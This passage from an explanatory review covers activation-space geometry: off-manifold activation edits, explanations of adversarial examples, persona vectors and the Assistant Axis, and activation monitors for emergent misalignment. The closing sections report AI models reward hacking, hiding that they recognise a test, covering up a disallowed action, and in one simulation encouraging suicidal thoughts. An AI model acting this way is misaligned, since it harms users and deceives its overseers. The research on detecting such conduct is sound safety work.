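- Unit 3 outputs a + b − c − d.

Each unit outputs zero instead if its result is negative. The circuit chooses class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the activations for B should turn them into A:

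| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits work, but the first works only through unit 3, a hidden pathway that is inactive for every natural activation. A researcher looking only at the class might wrongly conclude that the difference captures how the circuit recognises A.

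The paper suggests checking an edit by moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural activations for A. For both edits, this mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the circuit assigns to B, so both edits fail. However, this point is also the average of A's own two activations, so the check also rejects the second edit, which used only a unit that is active for A anyway. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, so steering along curves drawn through averages calls for some caution.

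An edit's effect can also stay dormant until the context changes. The paper adds a class C to the circuit, with a score that depends on unit 3 and on a number supplied by the context. With natural activations, the circuit outputs C only if that number is above 1.25, but with the first edited activation, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the edit only in contexts where the number is 0 would always see the expected answer, A, and would miss that the edited activation gives C when the number is 1.

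### What a successful edit proves

The simplest case of a misleading result needs no hidden unit. Suppose a network decides by the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12(h_3+h_4),$$

and h₁ always equals h₂ in natural activations. The first two terms then cancel, so only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision. Take the activation (1, 1, 1, 1), for which y is 1, and copy in the second number from (3, 3, −1, −1). The result is (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y is −1. The decision flips, apparently showing that the network decides by h₂. The paper considers such exact cancellation unlikely in practice, but the example makes the logical gap plain: a successful edit proves that the network can be made to produce an output in this way, and a claim about how it normally does so needs further evidence.

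Pushing an activation off the manifold matters a great deal for explanations, but less for steering, where the aim is to get a certain output, provided the edit has no dormant effects. Inserting values from real runs is probably safer than multiplying a feature many times over, as some experiments do. For example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one character count's position on its curve with another's. The new position was a natural one, although its combination with the rest of the activation may not have been.

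The paper recommends reporting how far edited activations lie from natural ones, not counting distance within the null space, and repeating edits in different contexts. In a practical test it describes, researchers find the natural activations closest to the edited one, fit a flat surface through them, and take the vector v from that surface to the edited activation. They then add v to many other natural activations. If the model's outputs don't change, v is probably harmless. The test can still miss a dormant effect, because nobody can try every context.

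### Training edits to stay close

The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by changing how DAS learns its directions. Ordinarily, DAS is rewarded only when swapping the directions produces the predicted output. They added a penalty on the distance between the edited activation ĥ and a natural target h*:

$$\tfrac12\|\hat h-h^*\|^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h^*).$$

The target is the average of natural activations that already have the values the edit is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, giving this penalty a small weight brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less successful.

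A second experiment used artificial activations for ten classes, with two meaningful coordinates and 16 of noise. Training DAS using only a version of the penalty restricted to the meaningful directions reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The edits succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. The penalty also helped when the researchers learned the directions on four classes and tested them on four others. Across 30 training runs, edits tended to be less successful when they were farther from natural activations, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in success. The runs used three training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of that correlation.

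The penalty reduces every departure from the natural activations, including harmless ones, and a smaller departure can still switch on a hidden pathway. The researchers have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. They tested the version of the penalty restricted to meaningful directions, but only on artificial data.

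## Are the inputs that fool a network off the data manifold?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong, although a person sees no difference. A classifier may call a photograph of a cat a dog after no pixel has changed by more than about 3% of its range. Researchers discovered this in 2013 and still disagree about the cause. One popular explanation is that the change moves the photograph off the data manifold, into a part of input space where training didn't determine what the network should do. This can't be the whole explanation, because although ordinary adversarial examples do leave the manifold where researchers can check, almost any small random change also moves an input off it.

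### The tilted boundary

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, x and y, and y is 0 in every natural image. The data manifold is then a horizontal line. Cats lie at (1, 0) and dogs at (−1, 0), and a linear classifier with weights a and b labels an image "cat" when ax + by is above zero. Because y is always 0 in training, the loss doesn't depend on b, and gradient descent leaves b at its starting value.

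If a is 1 and b is 0, the boundary is vertical, and a cat image is a distance of 1 from it. If b is 10, the boundary tilts until it almost lies along the line of images. Both classifiers classify every natural image correctly, but the tilted boundary passes through (0.99, −0.10), only 0.1 from the cat. Nearly all of that step is off the data manifold. Along the manifold, the cat is still 1 away from the boundary. Tanay and Griffin analysed this effect, called boundary tilting, in 2016.

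Many smaller weights on unused directions can bring the boundary as close as one large weight does. With 99 unused numbers, each with a weight of 1, the boundary is again 0.1 from the cat, and no number has to change by more than 0.01 to reach it. Photographs have thousands of numbers but, by most estimates, only a few dozen dimensions of natural variation, so small leftover weights could add up to a similar effect. Weight decay would remove the leftover weights in this example, but in a deep network the same weights often handle both used and unused directions, so it can't shrink only the unused part.

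### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested this explanation in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), using images whose manifold they knew exactly. They made the images by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Six numbers specify each transformation, so a program can search for the natural image closest to any altered one. For EMNIST, a set of real handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold near each image with a flat surface through the image and 50 near neighbours.

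They report that ordinary adversarial examples "almost always" leave the manifold, but give no percentage. For the letters, the natural image closest to an adversarial example was nearly always the original, so the change was almost perpendicular to the manifold. But a random change to a 784-pixel image would also be almost perpendicular to a six-dimensional manifold, with less than 1% of its squared length along it on average. The result therefore doesn't show that networks are unusually sensitive to changes that leave the manifold.

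Stutz and colleagues also looked for errors on the manifold, by varying the transformation of a letter or the inputs to a generative model (a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image). The networks made mistakes there too, for example on an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. Stutz and colleagues regard these as ordinary generalisation errors, because such images could have appeared in the test set. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error fell and the networks became harder to fool on the manifold, but ordinary adversarial examples still fooled them about as often.

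Even rare errors on the manifold can be close to most images. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues suggest that the high-dimensional geometry of the data manifold causes adversarial examples, and they study this with points on concentric spheres. Suppose natural images covered a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and a network got 1% of them wrong, all in one round patch. A typical image would be about 0.1 from the patch, while two typical images would be about 1.4 apart. In 20 dimensions, which is closer to the usual estimates for natural images, the distance to the patch would be about 0.5. For this explanation to work, natural images would therefore have to vary in more dimensions than researchers usually find.

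### Must a robust network be less accurate?

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the network also trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In the tilted-boundary example, the vertical boundary is both accurate and robust, although some researchers had argued that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict.

Stutz and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost in adversarial training to the network also having to learn patterns off the manifold. With 1.5 to 2 times as much data, adversarial training on the letters reached the accuracy of ordinary training. They also object that a theoretical argument for a conflict between robustness and accuracy allowed changes that alter an image's true class. Their experiments show that the conflict isn't inevitable, but they used small, simple images and don't establish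 how much data photographs would need.

### Useful features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the data does vary along the directions involved, in ways that help predict the label. Suppose the second number is 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. It now predicts the animal perfectly, so relying on it helps a classifier, but a change of 0.1 is enough to turn a cat's value into a dog's. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features.

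In one experiment, researchers made small changes to each training image until a network assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". Surprisingly, a new network trained only on these images still recognised many ordinary cats. The visible content no longer predicted the labels, so the new network must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned also worked on natural images.

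*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these features are as useful as ordinary ones. It argues that if they were, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) gives a geometric account that can explain the same experiment without special features. In this account, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole data manifold, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image is on the correct side.

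In a two-dimensional example, groups of cat and dog images alternate along a horizontal line at height 0. A network's boundary passes 0.1 below the cats and 0.1 above the dogs, and the network classifies everything above the boundary as a cat. We fool it by lowering the cats to −0.2 and raising the dogs to 0.2. We then label the lowered cats "dog" and the raised dogs "cat", and train a new network on these altered images. If the new boundary also passes 0.1 from each altered image, it matches the original boundary, so the new network classifies the original images correctly. If it passes more than 0.2 from each altered image, the new network misclassifies all the original images.

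Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on a line and on a plane. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, though it was small even before training.

They also claim that networks become especially sensitive to changes at right angles to the data manifold. To test this, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The first two columns of figures give the length of a change divided by the length of its part along the manifold. The last gives the distance to an error along the manifold divided by the ordinary distance.

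| Dataset | Adversarial change | Random change | Distance to an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

Errors along the manifold were about four to six times as far away, but a network equally sensitive in every direction would give ratios similar to those for random changes. Adversarial changes were more perpendicular to the manifold than random ones only on CIFAR-10. The figures therefore fit the example with 99 unused numbers, where the unused directions matter because there are so many of them, but give little support to the claim of special sensitivity. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why an image that fools one network often fools others.

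### Interference between features

A third account attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network packs concepts into overlapping directions. Suppose 300 other concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. To raise the reading for "cat" by 1, we could raise "cat" itself by 1, or we could raise "cat" by 0.25 and each of the others by 0.025. The second step has the same effect and is half as long. Natural images rarely activate so many concepts together.

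Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed in small artificial networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and vulnerability each cause the other, using networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. Making features rarer increased superposition and, with one exception, vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced both.

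In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could intervene only on robustness. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations better in more robust versions of the network, and they interpret this as a sign of less superposition. The better reconstruction could also mean that those activations occupied fewer directions.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the input change that should most effectively fool a small linear network. A standard search found changes nearly parallel to it, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weak evidence for the role of superposition, because a good search should find the best change in any linear network, with or without superposition. They also found that the share of adversarial examples that fooled a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks'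 arrangements of features became more alike, which offers an answer to the question Shamir and colleagues left open. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts imply different effects of adversarial training. If non-robust features are the cause, training should make the network rely on different features. If superposition is the cause, training should make the network pack its features less tightly. Shamir and colleagues expect the decision boundary to stay much the same, but with deeper dimples and sharper turns.

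Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the decision boundary around CIFAR-10 test images. In ordinary networks, the boundary tended to curve away from nearby images, as a dimple would. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images but made it flatter, which is evidence against the idea that such training makes it turn more sharply, at least at the points they measured. The training also changed which classes lay nearby.

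One study found that the decision boundary stayed close across subspaces of up to 50 dimensions, so adversarial examples don't lie in isolated pockets. If natural images vary in only about 20 dimensions, at least 30 of those 50 must lead off the data manifold. This fits every account that explains adversarial examples by directions in which the data doesn't vary.

The experiment with relabelled images provides another test, because it works with only some adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates examples that also fool other copies of a network, trained from different starting weights, from those that fool only one. A network trained on the second kind did not learn to classify ordinary images. After the random crops, flips and other changes used in training were applied, about 86% of the examples that fool only one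 network went back to their correct class, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial examples. Many of the smallest changes that fooled a network fooled only that one, while larger changes mostly fooled the other copies too.

So non-robust features can't explain every adversarial example. Examples that fool several networks may exploit such features, but networks that pack their concepts in similar ways would also share weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues' test therefore can't distinguish between non-robust features and superposition as the cause, and both could contribute.

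### How much of image space counts as a cat?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study all the images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this region had a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. They argue that such a large region must pass close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

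Their sampling method may explain part of this. They started from random noise and changed it until the network was confident. If a small change is enough, the results stay almost as spread out as the noise, so a high participation ratio partly reflects how easily the network is fooled. In CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the region for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the region for a bedroom. The correlation with robustness is real, but it doesn't show that dimension is the cause.

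### A manifold known only through a model

Nobody has a formula for the data manifold of photographs, so researchers approximate it with a generative model or an autoencoder. Stutz and colleagues could check this approach on their letters, and they found that some images the generative model placed on the manifold were not proper letters. For faces, most of the supposedly on-manifold examples looked unrealistic.

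Reconstruction errors can be larger than the adversarial changes under study. In Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, an adversarial change was about 0.3 long, but the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88. The mean squared error they also report implies a distance nearer 0.55, still longer than the adversarial change. They used the reconstructed surface only to find the manifold's local directions, but if the surface misses the image, those directions may be wrong too.

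The activation manifold is easier to study than the data manifold because researchers can record as many natural activations as they like. *GeoDetect* (2026) found that adversarial images produced CLIP activations that extended further in directions natural activations rarely use. These activations had left the activation manifold, but the images may still have been on the data manifold, since an unusual natural image could also produce unusual activations.

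## Can a language model's character be read from where its activations lie?

Some language models flatter their users, make up facts or give dangerous advice, and developers would like to detect these tendencies before they cause harm. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed that such traits correspond to directions in activation space, which they called persona vectors. In many experiments since then, the position of a model's activations along such a direction has risen and fallen with how strongly the model shows the trait. But the position also depends on what a conversation is about and how people word it, so a high value doesn't always mean the model has the trait.

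### Subtracting one average from another

To find a direction for "evil", researchers have the model answer the same questions in two characters. One set of instructions tells it to harm and manipulate people, and another tells it to be harmless. A typical question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, have a second model score the answers and keep only coherent ones that show the intended character. They average the activations over the tokens of these answers at one layer, then subtract:

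$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}.$$

When v is scaled to length 1, its dot product with an activation gives the activation's position along v. v can also serve as a steering vector.

Chen and colleagues studied traits including evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and hallucination (making things up) in models including Qwen2.5-7B. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), Chen's group found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector and how much of that trait the model showed. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar relation within a model trained to be evil, where answers further along the vector were more evil.

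Some of these directions form very early. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found working vectors in OLMo-3 7B after 0.22% of pretraining, about as soon as the model could write well enough for them to test it. The early vectors also steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Traits developed at different rates, and the vector for humour had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining.

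Steering doesn't strengthen every trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait "natural" if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 out of 100 and full steering adds no more than 10 points. Qwen had 24 natural traits and 28 that steering could amplify. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. But a trait that already scores 95 can gain only five points, so a small gain doesn't show that the direction has no effect. Steering away from the trait would be a better test.

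### A map of 275 characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five instructions for each role. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which these averages varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance.

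The main axis was nearly the same in all three models, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The Assistant, the default character that developers train into a chat model, lay almost at the consultants' end of this axis and somewhere in the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average activation across the roles.

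Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim another identity. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally said that it was a language model, but when steered it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Base models, which have had no chat training, described themselves more often as therapists or consultants when steered towards the Assistant. The Assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters that the model learned from ordinary text.

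Lu and colleagues tested what moves a model along the axis by having other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Activations stayed near the Assistant's end when the model helped with coding and writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from one answer to the next. The movement therefore looks more like a response to each message than gradual drift, although each message also depended on the conversation before it.

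Position also partly predicted harmful answers. Lu and colleagues asked a model to answer once in a role, then made a harmful request. The first answer's position correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers, so distance from the Assistant shows that the character has changed but not whether the new one is dangerous.

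### Keeping activations within their normal range

Lu and colleagues then prevented activations from moving too far from the Assistant, a method they call activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed, they replace each activation h with

$$h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\ 0).$$

With τ = 2, an activation at position 5 stays where it is, and one at −1 moves to 2. Ordinary steering shifts every activation by the same amount, including those already in the normal range, and can push them off the activation manifold.

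They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of recorded answers. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to draw the model into a harmful character. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama came to encourage suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

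This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because Lu and colleagues changed the position and the behaviour changed with it. The size of the effect is less certain, because they tried many combinations of layers and limits and reported the one that did best on these same tests. It might do less well on new ones. A 60% reduction would also still leave 32% of answers harmful if 80% were harmful before.

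### Is there one direction behind emergent misalignment?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 with models trained to write insecure code. Soligo and colleagues later found that the activations of models trained on different kinds of bad advice had shifted in nearly the same direction, and that they could use this direction to suppress misbehaviour across models.

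Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the network that produce the shift. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. On prompts outside those subjects, 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the activations along a direction associated with misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Three sets of five heads chosen at random would share even one head about once in a thousand tries.

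They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads reverted | With random heads reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the misbehaviour, at least on the nine prompts tested, but it is less clear what the direction represents. Haseeb and Tahir warn that it may encode the content or style of the answers they used to find it, which all came from the medical copy. The three copies also started from the same model, so they could share these heads because this kind of training changes them most easily.

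A direction could still be a useful warning sign without causing the behaviour. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four models' activations along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and fitted a formula that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from shifts along these directions. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On datasets not used to fit the formula, it missed about four of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on about five of 251 safe ones (2.0%), which was better than a single "evil" vector did.

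These results are impressive, but the 468 checkpoints came from only three datasets. One of these, a set of number sequences, produced no emergent misalignment in these models, so much of the test consisted of distinguishing its checkpoints from those trained on the two harmful datasets.

In Llama and Gemma, harmless training on ordinary mathematics problems also shifted activations in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Two Llama checkpoints had moved about equally far along the main direction of change, yet one gave 4% misaligned answers and the other 29%. Nghiem and colleagues needed all seven directions to tell them apart, and they caution that a new model or training method may require refitting the formula.

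### What else a direction might track

Subtracting averages captures every average difference between the two sets of answers, including differences in wording. Suppose evil answers differ from harmless ones by 3 on a coordinate for malice and by 4 on a coordinate for curtness. The persona vector is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. A curt but harmless answer at (0, 4) scores 3.2 along this vector, higher than the 1.8 for a malicious answer in a friendly tone at (3, 0).

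Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that persona vectors distinguished false training data from true data but did not show how much misalignment the false data would cause. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent news facts, each presented in two ways. One dataset came from instructions to assert the false version and never admit it was false, while the other described a world in which the false version was true. The second caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two datasets looked alike when projected onto eight persona vectors. Both differed from true data, most of all along the hallucination vector.

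Another direction was more informative. After training, the researchers used a linear probe to measure how much more strongly the model's activations represented the real fact as true than the false one. Among models trained to assert the false fact, this gap had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to assert what it still represents as false. The comparison with the persona vectors somewhat favors the probe, because the researchers applied the probe to models after training but used the vectors to examine the data beforehand.

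Activations also reflect the text a model is reading. In Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate the story so far for happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Separately, without asking about emotions, they recorded the activation at the end of each sentence and fitted a curved surface to these activations. Emotions lay on this surface roughly according to how pleasant and how energetic they are, and each story traced a path across it as the mood changed.

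The path contains information that an average would lose, since a story that moves from grief to joy could have the same average position as one that moves from joy to grief. But the researchers didn't alter a path to see whether the model would continue the story differently, so the evidence is correlational. The emotions are also the story's, so an activation near "sadness" may only mean that the model is reading something sad. A monitor for malice could similarly raise a false alarm when a model summarises a crime novel.

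Different signs of bad character don't always go together. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for a model's assessment of itself were perpendicular in every model it examined. It concludes that narrow harmful training doesn't produce a single, coherent "malicious" persona. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the result shows only that the two directions have little in common. But that still makes a model's description of itself a poor check on its behaviour.

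Successful steering doesn't show which direction a model uses. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out that adding a vector from the later layers' null space to a steering vector doesn't change its effect. In their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, two ways of extracting a vector for the same trait gave quite different directions with similar effects. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart. Such comparisons mean little unless each vector has a clear effect, because two vectors that hardly change the text will also seem equivalent. The early vectors in OLMo-3 are better evidence because they steered the finished model despite being more than 70 degrees from the final ones.

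### Reading activations in practice

Monitoring activations has become more urgent as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work that can improve safety soon.

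Researchers can translate activations into ordinary text, so they don't have to choose a list of traits in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. This was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a description can allow that even if some of its statements are false.

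Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes narrower monitors that look for one kind of misbehaviour. These probes detect when a model is cheating to earn a reward, quickly enough to use while the model is running. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in such results. Lindsey, at Anthropic, says it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Lindsey's team also uses interpretability after the fact, to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a real computer system or tried to cover up a disallowed action.
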